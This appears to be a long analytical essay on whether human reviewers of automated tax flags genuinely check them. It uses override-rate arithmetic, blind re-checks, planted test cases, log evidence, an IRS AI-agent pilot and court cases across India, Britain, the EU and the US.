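If a tax authority asked reviewers for reasons only when they overrode a flag, as the Polish job centres did with their clerks, its log would not explain why reviewers accepted false flags. Those are the flags that harm taxpayers, who rarely have cause to complain about a rejected one.

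A good written reason names a fact that someone else can check. "Flag correct" adds no information beyond the reviewer's click. "Concrete surround visible, whole pool inside the owner's boundary" is nearly as short, but the reviewer has to look at the boundary to write it, and a colleague can check it against the photograph and the map.

The authority can fairly object that recording reasons takes time. If a short reason takes 20 seconds to write, 10,000 flags need about 56 extra hours. The 280,000 newly detected buildings that French officials had to analyse would need more than 1,500 hours, close to a working year for one person. Drop-down menus are faster, but a reviewer can choose "confirmed by image" as thoughtlessly as "approve".

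It would take less time to require a written reason for only, say, one in ten acceptances, chosen at random after the reviewer has clicked. Reviewers could not save their attention for those cases because they would not know in advance which ones they would have to explain. A reviewer who had nothing to write could reopen the flag.

### The override rate

The override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject or change, is the easiest figure for an authority to take from a log. The authority cannot safely infer rubber-stamping from a low rate or care from a high one.

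Suppose software produces 10,000 flags and reviewers override 100 of them, or 1%. A separate team then re-checks a random sample of the flags without knowing what the reviewers decided, and finds that 20% of the sample were false. That suggests about 2,000 false flags in all. Even if every override was right, reviewers caught only 100 of these, or about 5%, and let about 1,900 through.

If the separate team had found that only 1% of the flags were false, that would have meant about 100 false flags, and the 100 overrides could mean that reviewers caught every one. A 1% override rate can therefore result from either a nearly worthless check or a perfect one.

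The general relationship is:

override rate = (share of flags that are false × share of those caught) + (share of flags that are true × share of those wrongly rejected)

The override rate is *r* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*, where *p* is the share of flags that are false, *c* is the share of false flags that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of true flags that they wrongly reject. The log records only *r*. The other three can vary a great deal while *r* stays the same, as in these five cases, each with 10,000 flags and 100 overrides.

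| False flags | Overrides that were right | Overrides that were wrong | Share of false flags caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 50 | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 80 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% |

A reviewer who rejected one flag in a hundred at random, without looking at any, would on average produce the third or fifth of these results.

A high override rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose 20% of 10,000 flags are false and reviewers override 20%. They may have found every false flag, but they would reach the same rate by rejecting every fifth flag without looking at it. That would catch 400 false flags and clear 1,600 people who had something to correct.

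An override rate means little without an independent estimate of how many flags are false. The French tax authority had something close to such an estimate from owners' replies to its letters. Researchers had nothing similar for the Polish job centres, so the low override rate there could have meant that staff agreed with the system, had given up challenging it, or both.

### Re-checking a sample

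The independent estimate has to come from a random sample of all flags rather than from appealed cases, because people who appeal differ from people who pay. The official doing the re-check should not see the software's score or the reviewer's decision. The official should also receive some unflagged returns in the same pile, so that a return's presence there does not suggest a problem.

A sample of a few hundred flags can be enough to show that a review is failing. Suppose 80 of 400 re-checked flags turn out to be false. The estimated rate is 20%, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is about 16% to 24%. Out of 10,000 flags, that means about 1,600 to 2,400 are false. If reviewers overrode only 100 flags, they caught at most about 4% to 6% of the false ones.

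Reviewers are harder to assess when the software is accurate. If only 4 of the 400 re-checked flags are false, the estimated rate is 1%, with an interval from about 0.3% to 2.5%. That means roughly 30 to 250 false flags among the 10,000. Reviewers who made 100 overrides missed at least 150 false flags if the true number is 250, but at least 70 of their overrides were mistakes if it is 30. An authority that believes its software is nearly always right therefore needs thousands of re-checks to prove that its reviewers are doing their job well.

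The authority can learn about the overrides with much less work by re-checking them directly. If reviewers rejected 100 of 10,000 flags, a sample of 400 flags will include only about four of those rejections, but the authority can re-check all 100.

The re-check must also use better evidence than the original review. Two officials who look at the same blurred photograph may both mistake a tarpaulin for a pool, so their agreement would not show that the pool exists. To confirm that it does, somebody has to ask the owner or visit the property.

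### Planted test cases

An authority can measure its reviewers more directly by adding flags it knows are false to their queue, as the Dutch regulator's draft guidance suggested. If it plants 50 over a few months and reviewers reject five, they have caught 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. Even a test this small is enough to establish that reviewers miss more than three-quarters of such flags.

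A sample of 50 false flags would not be enough to prove that the reviewers work well. If they had rejected 48 of the 50, the confidence interval for their rejection rate would run from about 86% to above 99%, so they might be missing anywhere from one false flag in 200 to one in seven.

The interval also assumes that the results are independent. If ten reviewers received five planted flags each, a total of five catches might mean that one careful reviewer caught all five of theirs and the other nine caught none. No reviewer's catch rate would then be near the 10% average, and the remedy would be to find out what the careful reviewer did differently.

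Real cases that the authority has since corrected probably make the best test material, because invented ones may look fake. Before any letter goes out, the authority has to withdraw every planted flag that reviewers accepted. It should also keep checking the overrides, because a reviewer who rejected every flag would score 100% on the planted cases.

An authority can check the results of planted cases and blind re-checks against each other. In the example with 2,000 false flags, the re-check implied that reviewers caught at most 5%, which is within the 3% to 22% range from the planted cases. If reviewers had caught 80% of the planted flags, the authority would have to ask whether the flags were too obvious or staff had learned to recognise them.

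The formula can also be used to estimate the share of flags that are false from the override rate. If reviewers catch 10% of false flags and never reject a true one, an override rate of 1% means that about 10% of all flags are false. The catch rate is so uncertain that the real share could be anything from about 5% to 30%, but an authority with no other estimate would at least know that its software was not 99% accurate.

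### Time per case

An official who approves 43 draft assessments in an eight-hour day, as in Shiv Kumar Nayyar's case, has about 11 minutes for each. An official who approves 85, as in *Sapna Gupta*, has less than six. Both are high estimates, because they assume that the official took no breaks, did no other work and had all the drafts at the start of the day.

Average review times can also hide large differences between cases. An official who handles 100 flags in eight hours spends an average of 4.8 minutes on each. But if ten difficult flags took 40 minutes each, the other 90 got an average of 53 seconds. A good reviewer might divide the day that way, or 90 people might have got no real check. The individual times in the log would show the pattern, but not which explanation was right.

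Opening and closing times record how long a file was open, which may include time the reviewer spent at lunch. A very short time is somewhat better evidence that the reviewer didn't check the case, but they may have studied it the day before or discussed it in a meeting, as the Indian tax department said its superiors had done.

The authority needs a benchmark for each kind of flag to interpret the review times in the log. It could time several trained officials as they carefully review a sample. If they needed three to eight minutes for a fraud flag, and half the logged approvals took under 20 seconds, the authority would need to explain the difference. Twenty seconds may be enough to check an aerial photograph.

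Some log entries can be interpreted without a benchmark. Forty approvals within the same second must have come from a bulk command. If the log records that a taxpayer's 100-page reply was open for only 15 seconds, or was never opened, nobody has read it.

### Australia's 84,000 notices

Critics of a tax authority often have only an annual total, not the time spent on each case. In November 2026, one such total led to an argument in Australia about director penalty notices, which the ATO uses to collect certain unpaid company taxes and pension contributions from directors personally. According to the Tax Ombudsman's *ATO's administration of Director Penalty Notices* (2026), the ATO issued more than 84,000 notices in 2024–25, up 136% from the year before.

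In *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations* (Santhebennur, 2026), a tax specialist questioned how the ATO could issue so many notices. The ATO replied that it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or to determine what anyone owes. A specialist quoted in *‘Why are we doing DPNs in bulk?’* (Santhebennur, 2026) called the way the rules were applied "unjust" and "inequitable".

The total does not show how much attention each notice got. Spread over 250 working days, 84,000 notices come to 336 a day. Ten officials would have about 14 minutes for each notice, and 200 officials would have nearly five hours. Some of the work also overlaps. The notices went to directors of about 64,000 companies, and an official who has confirmed a company's debt need not confirm it again for another director of the same company.

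The growth is more suggestive than the total. If the same staff had worked the same hours, their time per notice would have fallen by more than half, but the ATO was strengthening its debt collection and may have assigned more people to it. The size of the increase is also somewhat uncertain. The Ombudsman's percentage implies about 35,600 notices for the previous year, whereas *A resourcing shift in the ATO?* (Butler, O'Connell and Gamble, 2025) gives 26,702, which would mean the number more than tripled.

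The ATO's answer doesn't settle the matter either, because even a program without AI can send a letter that nobody has read. The computer that produced Joseph Pintarich's letter only filled in a template. The lawyers Butler and colleagues suggest that the increasing automation of debt collection may help explain why some directors received notices in error.

In *Second Commissioner Kirsten Fish’s speech at the CPA Tax Forum 2026*, Fish (2026) said that the ATO's machine-learning models prioritise work and do not make decisions. The ATO nevertheless lists "decision making and administrative action" among its uses of AI. In a copy of its transparency statement kept by ANU Cybernetics, the ATO promises that a human will always make decisions that adversely affect taxpayers' rights. These statements are consistent if the software prepares decisions and people make them, but they do not show what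 those people check.

Checking the unpaid amount on a director penalty notice may take little judgment, but assessing the director's circumstances may take much more, for instance if they had left the company, were seriously ill or became a director under coercion. The Ombudsman is reviewing whether the ATO considers such circumstances consistently, and expects to report by April 2027. The number of notices the ATO had to withdraw, and the reasons, would be better evidence than the 84,000 figure.

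### How records can mislead

Once managers judge reviewers by a number in the log, reviewers have a reason to produce that number. Suppose a tax authority, embarrassed by a 1% override rate, demands 5%. If only 100 of 10,000 flags are false, reviewers must now reject 500, and at least 400 of those rejections will be wrong. A cap on overrides causes the opposite error, because reviewers who reach it must accept flags they know are false.

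Identical reasons are easy to find by searching the log, but harder to interpret because a repeated reason can be accurate. "Farm tarpaulin" may appear in 50 entries because 50 cases involved farm tarpaulins. Repeated use of "all submissions carefully considered" is more suspicious, particularly if some of the taxpayers never made a submission. The authority can compare the stated reason with the file for a few entries.

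If colleagues share a login, the log attributes all their work to one person. A supervisor facing a deadline might lend a password to an assistant, and the log would then show the right official approving every case. Accounts that stay active after staff leave cause a similar problem. FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says* mentions a TIGTA finding that departed IRS staff had kept access to sensitive internal systems. This weakens the assumption that the name in a log identifies the person at the keyboard, though it is not evidence that anyone used such an account to approve a flag.

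Later edits can make a poor review look careful. The supervisor in the LakePoint case put a false date on a penalty approval, and the date of a computer file helped expose it. A well-designed log keeps every original entry, adds each correction as a new entry with its own time and author, and sends a copy of each entry to a system the reviewing department does not control.

The IRS has improved at sending such copies, at least for security logs. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026* (2026) reports that 16 of 413 systems with sensitive information were not sending logs to the central monitoring tool in July, compared with 53 of 389 a year earlier. TIGTA also found that 841 privileged service accounts, which have unusually broad powers, were outside the system meant to manage them. An authority that relies on a log in court should know which accounts could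 have altered it.

### An agent that "builds a case"

All these records assume that the reviewer looked at the evidence. Software can now also read the evidence, summarise it and draft the reasons.

On 13 November 2026 Jim Clifford, an IRS official, described a pilot of an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, machine-learning models already flag unusual returns, which the IRS compares with other data to find a high risk of fraud or identity theft. The agent would then organise the correspondence, read and summarise what the taxpayer sent, "build a case" and hand it to an employee who is ready to decide. Clifford said that people would still make the judgments, and gave no date for wider use.

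The IRS has a strong reason to want this. Its workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026). Employees who spend less time sorting paper have more time to think about each case. Revenue agents can already use generative AI to draft audit reports, which they then review and finalise.

In *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (Contestability, 2026), Kerry Thornhill asks whether an IRS employee will see the taxpayer's original pages or only the AI agent's summary. In Thornhill's hypothetical case, the IRS holds a woman's return for identity checks. She replies that she moved in March and attaches her lease, a household bill and confirmation from her employer. The agent summarizes this as "address documents provided", and the employee, working through a queue, keeps the hold.

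An override log would not detect that mistake. The employee might read the summary carefully and draw the only sensible conclusion from it. Suppose the agent leaves the decisive document out of its summary for 10 of every 100 replies that should clear the taxpayer, and employees open the original pages in one case out of five, regardless of what the summary contains. On average, eight of those 100 taxpayers would get a decision from somebody who never saw their best evidence.

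The log for such a case should therefore contain the original reply, the summary, the agent's version and instructions, and a list of the original pages that the employee opened. The authority could also test the whole process by planting replies whose decisive document is on page 37. If the employee decided such a case wrongly, the log would show whether the agent had left the document out of the summary or the employee had ignored it.

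### Missing paperwork for the software itself

The IRS has not always kept such records for its existing AI. In September 2026 TIGTA reported on five high-impact tools that help the agency select work. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and the other three had assessments under older guidance. Only one had records of data-quality testing.

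IRS staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data for all five tools and found it fit for use. They may well have done so, but an outsider could not confirm it for four of the tools. A taxpayer who hears that an official checked a flag is in the same position. The tools draw on a data warehouse, and its internal web page includes advice to staff not to rely on the warehouse in place of the source systems for operational decisions. If an error in the warehouse caused a flag, a reviewer who checks the flag against the warehouse may see the same error and not catch it.

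TIGTA warned that poor documentation could lead to inaccurate or biased results, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. TIGTA did not find that the five tools had wrongly selected anyone. The IRS accepted the recommendations, said it had introduced standard data checks in July, and promised to finish the impact assessments by November 2026.

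The IRS's list of AI tools has also had gaps, so people who rely on it may not know which logs to ask for. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the list omitted several tools that IRS officials said the agency had contracted to help build criminal cases.

### Three judgments that did not exist

An Indian case shows what can happen when an official signs reasons that nobody has checked. In March 2025 an assessing officer raised the income of the company KMG Wires from ₹30.9 million to ₹279.1 million. The Bombay High Court's order of 6 October 2025, reproduced in TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025), describes two additions to the company's income.

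About ₹21.6 million came from purchases that the officer rejected, mainly because the supplier had supposedly not answered a letter. The supplier had answered on 8 March, 19 days before the assessment, with about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and tax returns. The officer never weighed this reply against the tax department's own evidence. Department staff had visited the supplier's address and found no such business, and a guard told them that copper work had gone on there about 18 months earlier.

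The remaining ₹226.6 million came from directors' loans. The officer had counted the balance already outstanding at the start of the year, and justified this by citing three court decisions that did not exist. The officer had also not shown the company the calculation or given it a chance to respond.

The judges cancelled the assessment and ordered a new one, without deciding whether the additions were correct. They told the department to explain where the officer had found the decisions, and observed that officials must cross-check AI results before using them. They did not find that AI had invented the cases. Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* calls them AI-generated, which is likely but unproven, since the officer could have copied them from a colleague's draft. In either case, looking up the three names would have exposed the problem in minutes.

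On 22 September 2025, while the case was before the court, the department issued an order to correct the references. Such a correction may improve the legal argument, but it is not evidence that anyone considered the law in March.

### When software writes the reasons

Written reasons used to be fairly good evidence that an official had thought about a case, because it was hard to explain why a particular invoice was unconvincing without looking at it. Software can now produce a specific, fluent explanation for every flag in seconds. A sign-off beneath such an explanation shows that an official with the necessary authority let it go out, but not whether the official read it, agreed with it or compared it with the evidence.

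Tax authorities can point out that officials have always signed other people's drafts, but a human assistant who drafts a decision has normally read the file and can answer questions about it. If software processes the file and writes the draft, and the official only skims the result, no person has considered the taxpayer's case.

The authority's better argument is that software may read files more reliably than a hurried official. A program that listed every document on file would have alerted the KMG officer to the supplier's reply. Refusing such help might leave more replies unread, and it would not make reviews more meaningful.

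The authority can make the official's own contribution visible in the log by having the official record a provisional view before the draft appears, and by keeping both the draft and the final version. Changes to the draft are useful evidence if they concern facts or law, but an official who knows that somebody counts changes can make trivial ones. An unchanged draft proves little by itself, since it may have been right.

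Planted errors would be more informative here too. An authority could occasionally insert a false statement into a draft, such as a reference to an invoice that is not in the file or a judgment that does not exist, and stop the case before it reaches the taxpayer if the official signs. In ordinary drafts, each statement could link to the page that supports it, so that it takes seconds to check. If the agent saves an official half an hour of reading, spending five minutes on the original pages would still save 25 minutes.

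## How a taxpayer obtains the records and who must prove what

The tax authority holds all of these records, while the taxpayer usually has only a notice, which may not even name an official. Thomas Elsbury, who advises companies on British tax relief for research and development (R&D), told the First-tier Tribunal that small companies had to write to a central HMRC address and received replies with no caseworker's name or contact details (*Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner*, 2025). Such a company cannot tell whether one person, several people or nobody considered its claim.

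A taxpayer who suspects that a review was a rubber stamp can ask for reasons, the file, personal data or official records, and can seek disclosure in court. The time limit for an appeal, normally 30 days in Britain, keeps running in the meantime, so the taxpayer may have to appeal before any useful answer arrives.

### Reasons and the file

The easiest step is to write back and ask why. Dutch law entitles the taxpayer to a fairly full answer. In its 2024 advice to the finance ministry, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) wrote that a public body must explain which rules its system used, why they are relevant, and how it developed and validates them. If software selected the taxpayer for a check, the authority must in principle give the reason no later than when it announces its decision. It must disclose its use of automated risk selection even in an assessment that no official examined.

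The reasons a tax authority gives mostly explain why it thinks tax is due, and seldom how the official reached that view. A reason such as "your pool is fixed to the ground" could come from an hour's work or a single click. But the reasons can show that the official overlooked something the taxpayer had written, which gives the taxpayer a specific point to raise in court.

In *Glencore Agriculture Hungary* (2019), a VAT case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a tax authority must let a trader see the evidence it relies on, as well as documents that could help the trader's defence. This includes evidence from investigations of other firms. The authority can withhold some material, for instance to protect business secrets or other people's privacy. A similar right would have helped the Indian firms caught up in the false report about Vasuki, because they needed evidence from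 another office's file.

A taxpayer who asks only for "the file" may receive the correspondence and the sign-off but not the override log, which may be in a separate system. A safer request names the log, any notes, and the instructions given to reviewers.

### A request for personal data

In the European Union, individuals can also demand a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The regulation protects only people, so companies do not have this right. When a decision is solely automated, the article adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

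The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what that information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's software rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed the mathematical formula and her value for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it was telling the truth.

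The Court of Justice held instead that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied, even if the system was complex. The explanation had to be clear enough for her to understand which of her data the agency had used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

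For a tax flag, such an explanation might be that the software would not have selected the return if the home repair deduction had been €2,000 lower. The taxpayer would then know which receipts to look for.

This right to an explanation applies only if the decision was solely automated. An authority can reply that it doesn't have to explain the software's logic because an official reviewed the flag. The taxpayer then has to show that the review was nominal, which may be what they needed the explanation for.

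The ordinary right to a copy of one's data does not have this problem. The Court of Justice pointed out that the Austrian woman could use it to obtain the credit profile itself. A taxpayer can likewise ask for the flag, any risk score and any label on their record.

The right extends to some log entries. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know the dates and purposes of each look, but not normally the employees' names. The dates alone could help a taxpayer, for example by showing that nobody opened the record between the flag and the demand.

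Authorities can refuse part of a request. British law lets HMRC withhold personal data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice the assessment or collection of tax. The GDPR allows other countries to pass similar restrictions, but in 2024 the AP knew of no Dutch law that imposed one to protect supervision or fraud control.

### What airline passengers must be able to find out

The most detailed European ruling on reviewing automated matches concerns air travel. EU law requires member states to screen passenger records automatically for possible terrorists and serious criminals, and to have a person review each match. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the digital rights network EDRi, cites an official estimate that the screening falsely identifies five out of six of the people it flags.

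In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union required each country to give its human reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for checking a match. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, highlights the passage on legal remedies, under which affected people must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. They need to understand how the screening works, but the authority does not have to give them the criteria at that stage. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program. The people suing must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

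The ruling does not bind tax offices directly, but written review criteria would be just as useful for tax flags because a taxpayer could compare the checks the reviewer was supposed to make with those recorded in the log.

The AP has already applied another part of the ruling to tax. It advised that an authority may not use a selection rule if nobody can properly test its criteria, such as the weights in a neural network. Otherwise, a taxpayer who suspected discrimination would have no way to prove it. This standard could rule out many machine-learning systems, although the Belastingdienst uses few of them.

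### One number from India, six questions in Britain

Freedom of information laws let people ask for a public body's records even if the records are not about them. One such request uncovered the 43 same-day approvals that helped to defeat the assessment of Shiv Kumar Nayyar. Neetu Nayyar made the request, according to the tribunal's account, which the Delhi High Court quoted. The information officer who replied was the Additional Commissioner, whose own approvals were in question. The tribunal could not identify the taxpayers in the other 29 cases from the reply, but it did not need their names. The tax department did not dispute the number of approvals.

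The request worked because it was simple and sought only the number of approvals on one date. The department had little reason to withhold that number, since it discloses nobody's income and wouldn't help a tax evader.

Elsbury's request was much broader. In December 2023 he asked HMRC six sets of questions about the use of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, by the team that checks R&D claims. They covered the models' purposes, suppliers, data security, results, human oversight and future plans. In January 2024 HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it, because disclosure could prejudice tax collection. Eight months later, during the ICO's investigation, HMRC called that answer a mistake and refused to confirm or deny whether it held the information. The ICO accepted the refusal.

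The First-tier Tribunal overturned the regulator's decision in August 2025. It compared HMRC's change of position to forcing a genie "back in its bottle", and noted that HMRC had argued there was a risk of fraud but supplied no evidence. It also found that HMRC's letters indicated the use of AI. That finding is weak because it relied on Elsbury's examples of American spellings, dashes and passages that did not fit the facts, and neither HMRC nor the regulator attended the hearing to challenge them. Many people use dashes, but a letter that gets the facts of a claim wrong is more worrying, whether a person or AI wrote it.

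The ruling required HMRC to state whether it held the information sought in each part of the request, and then either supply it or issue a new refusal with grounds. Professional advisers reported the ruling more broadly, as a duty to reveal whether HMRC had used AI, for example in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) and *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used* (Hussey, 2025).

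HMRC then answered that its R&D compliance team did not use generative AI, which was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of ‘cover-up’ over staff’s unauthorised use of AI* reports that advisers disputed this, saying some caseworkers had used AI tools on R&D claims in 2023, against official policy. One source said HMRC had disciplined several people for using AI in correspondence. Elsbury called the reply "smoke and mirrors". HMRC maintained that it had not used the technology for R&D claims and that a human opens, manages and decides each enquiry.

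HMRC could be describing its policy accurately even if some staff broke the rules. Unauthorised use of AI may leave no policy, contract or assessment for a freedom of information request to find. In another case, covered in Solicitors Journal's *Deborah Cox v The Information Commissioner*, the tribunal confirmed that the law gives access to recorded information but does not require an authority to compose an answer to a question. Requesting particular records, such as staff guidance or the number of disciplinary cases, is therefore better than asking HMRC how it uses AI.

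The question is also becoming too general to be useful. By April 2026, HMRC was rolling out 29,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and preparing to switch on AI agents (Horton, 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*). A taxpayer now needs to know what a tool did in their own case and whether an official checked it. British law treats a request for that information as a request for personal data, not a freedom of information request.

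Elsbury waited almost 20 months for the ruling. This route can produce evidence about an office's habits, but usually too late to help anyone decide whether to appeal.

### Disclosure in a British court

In an ordinary British tax appeal, HMRC has to disclose only the documents it intends to rely on. If an aerial photograph is enough to prove that a pool exists, HMRC has no reason to rely on a log showing that the reviewer barely looked at the photo.

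Judicial review gives the taxpayer access to more records, because HMRC then has a duty of candour and must disclose everything relevant to the decision, including documents that help the taxpayer. A claim that the official never considered the case would normally be brought by judicial review, while the dispute over the tax goes to the tax tribunal, so the taxpayer may have to pay for two sets of proceedings.

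Mondaq's *Finding The Natural Balance* describes a possible way around this. In *Natural Balance Foods* (2025), a company argued that HMRC had to tax its flapjacks in line with HMRC's published policy, and asked for internal papers about changes to that policy. The tribunal held that the papers were necessary to decide the appeal and that the duty of candour applied, because the company had raised a public-law argument. HMRC disputes that the tax tribunal can hear such arguments. Tribunals have mostly allowed them in certain VAT appeals, but the point is unsettled, and tribunals may not have the power to hear them for other taxes.

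### The American rule against questioning officials

A taxpayer might prefer to question the reviewer directly, but American courts rarely allow this. The rule comes from a dispute over the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture set in the 1930s for agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents said that he had not considered the evidence himself, and in 1936 the Supreme Court let them try to prove it, because "the one who decides must hear". Their lawyers later questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted.

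In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court said this questioning should never have taken place. Lawyers cannot cross-examine a judge about how the judge reached a decision, and the Court thought administrative officials deserved the same respect. The rule also has a strong practical justification, since senior officials would otherwise spend much of their time testifying about old decisions.

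The main exceptions come from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), about a motorway through a park in Memphis. If officials have made formal findings, a challenger needs a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning the officials. Without such findings, questioning them may be the only way for the court to learn why they acted. In a 2019 case about adding a citizenship question to the census, the Supreme Court relied partly on evidence outside the official record and concluded that the government's stated reason was contrived.

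The exception for missing findings seems to fit cases where an official approves a software flag without giving reasons. Applying it there would expose authorities to more questioning when they record no reasons, which would give them a sensible incentive to record some. In tax cases, however, judges have generally refused to let taxpayers question the supervisors who approved penalties. To get that permission, a taxpayer would need something closer to the false date in the LakePoint case.

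*Morgan* is a weaker objection to producing an override log, because it protects an official's reasoning and the log records actions, such as opening a document at 10:14. A court does not need to ask what an official thought of a letter to establish that nobody opened it, though an authority could still object that the taxpayer only wants the times in order to guess what the official was thinking.

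### The case for secrecy

Tax authorities have a serious reason to hide how their software selects people. If evaders knew it flagged deductions above €5,000, many would claim €4,900. HMRC argued in Elsbury's case that details of its technology would show evaders its methods and where it was concentrating its resources. R&D relief is an attractive target for criminals because it can produce cash payments. The regulator added that uncertainty about what HMRC held was a deterrent. In the United States, Congress lets the IRS withhold its standards for selecting returns if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

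This reasoning is strongest for the thresholds and weights in a selection rule. It hardly applies to the record of a review, because an evader gains nothing from learning that an official had a file open for nine seconds. A reviewer's checklist is a harder case, since a fraudster might learn from it which false documents would be convincing.

Secrecy can also discourage honest people. Elsbury knew of small firms that had repaid relief worth £5,000 to £10,000, with interest, to avoid the time, stress and legal fees of an argument with HMRC. R&D claims had fallen from 80,000–90,000 in earlier years to 66,000 in 2022–23. The tribunal thought it plausible that distrust explained as much of the fall as the deterrence of fraud did, but it had no evidence that could separate the two.

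Authorities and courts can often protect a selection rule without refusing all information. The AP accepts that an authority may withhold details before its decision if early disclosure would seriously endanger the purpose of the check. If parliament passes a suitable law, the authority could also give a more abstract explanation. For example, it might tell a taxpayer that the software compared their travel costs with those of similar businesses, without revealing how large a difference triggers a flag.

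In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that an organisation that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much to release. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country cannot decide in advance how the interests will be weighed. The ruling does not deal specifically with tax selection rules, but the same procedure would suit them.

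When only the judge sees the material, the taxpayer cannot correct it. In Elsbury's case, the tribunal read a closed bundle of documents, and in its summary for him it described HMRC's secret arguments only as a more detailed explanation of HMRC's position. The tribunal also put some of its own reasons in a confidential annex, so he won partly for reasons he could not read. A taxpayer who is losing has more need to see the material, because he may know facts the judge does not. For example, if the records place a pool inside the owner's boundary, only the owner may know that the boundary moved last year.

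EU rules for court cases about trade secrets offer a better model. The judge can limit access to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. None of them may use or disclose the secret. A tax court could restrict access to a selection rule in the same way. For small tax bills, it would make more sense for a regulator to inspect the system once on behalf of everyone it flags.

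### Who has to prove that the review was real

In most tax disputes the taxpayer has to show that the assessment is wrong. This is reasonable when the dispute is about how much they earned, because they have the receipts. Where the presumption of regularity applies, the taxpayer must also offer evidence first when the dispute is about whether an official considered the case.

Evidence that the office was busy, or that the software often makes mistakes, is unlikely to be enough, because it does not show what happened to the taxpayer's own file. Courts have responded to more specific facts, such as 43 approvals in a day or an assessment of a company for a year before it existed. The authority then needs to answer them. In Nayyar's case, the tax department argued that the Additional Commissioner had been involved from the start, but the Delhi High Court's order mentions no meeting note or other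 record of that involvement.

European data protection law puts the burden of proof on the authority from the start. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with it. The AP applies this to human review, saying that an authority must be able to account for the review if necessary, so that the person selected can defend themselves in court. Uber lost its Amsterdam case because it could not show what its two reviewers had contributed. If a file contains only an approval, the taxpayer could therefore lose in an American court, but the authority could lose in a Dutch one.

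When the authority has the burden of proof on a point and no record or witness to support it, it loses on that point. Before Parliament changed the law, HMRC would have lost to Peter Marano because it had no evidence that an officer was involved. A court needs an adverse inference only to conclude that the missing record would have helped the taxpayer.

Indian evidence law allows judges to presume that officials acted properly and that evidence a party withholds would have damaged its case. Both presumptions are optional, so the judge decides which fits the facts. American federal civil rules are stricter about lost electronic records, allowing a judge to presume that a record was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to keep it from the other side.

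The reason the log is missing should determine how much a court infers from it.

| What happened to the log | Reasonable inference |
|---|---|
| The office never kept one | Little about this particular case |
| The office deleted it on a fixed schedule, before any complaint | Little, unless the law required the office to keep it longer |
| The log is complete except for this taxpayer's entry | There may have been no review |
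| The office deleted it after the taxpayer asked for it | The entry would probably have helped the taxpayer |
| The authority will not show it even to a judge | The entry would probably have helped the taxpayer |

Suppose 20% of approvals are rubber stamps, and the system logs 95% of real reviews but only 40% of rubber stamps. Out of 100 approvals, 16 will have no log entry, and 12 of those will be rubber stamps. A missing entry therefore raises the probability of a rubber stamp from 20% to 75%. If the system logs nothing at all, a missing entry leaves the probability at 20%.

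If the taxpayer always had the burden of proof, an authority would benefit from keeping no log of its reviews. A court could remove that advantage by requiring the authority to prove that a review took place whenever it chose not to record one. The authority could still call the reviewer as a witness, so losing a log to a server failure would not automatically cancel a tax that somebody owes. A taxpayer who receives a doubtful notice should immediately ask the office in writing to preserve the log, because the office will then find it much harder to explain a later deletion as routine.

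## What happens when the review was only nominal

A taxpayer can obtain the log, prove that the reviewer never opened the file, and still owe the full amount. Courts' responses to a defective review range from cancelling the assessment to declining to hear the complaint.

| What the court does | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the assessment | India, *Shiv Kumar Nayyar* | The law made a superior's considered approval a condition of assessing at all |
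| Cancels only the penalty | United States, *Chai* | Congress required a supervisor's approval for the penalty, not for the tax |
| Sends the case back | India, *SRU Steels* | The officer still had to deal with the company's reply |
| Stops the authority from using what it found | Netherlands, Supreme Court guidance of 2021 | The authority may have chosen whom to check on a ground such as religion |
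| Accepts a later hearing instead | EU law on VAT and customs, as Dutch courts apply it | An earlier hearing would not have changed the result |
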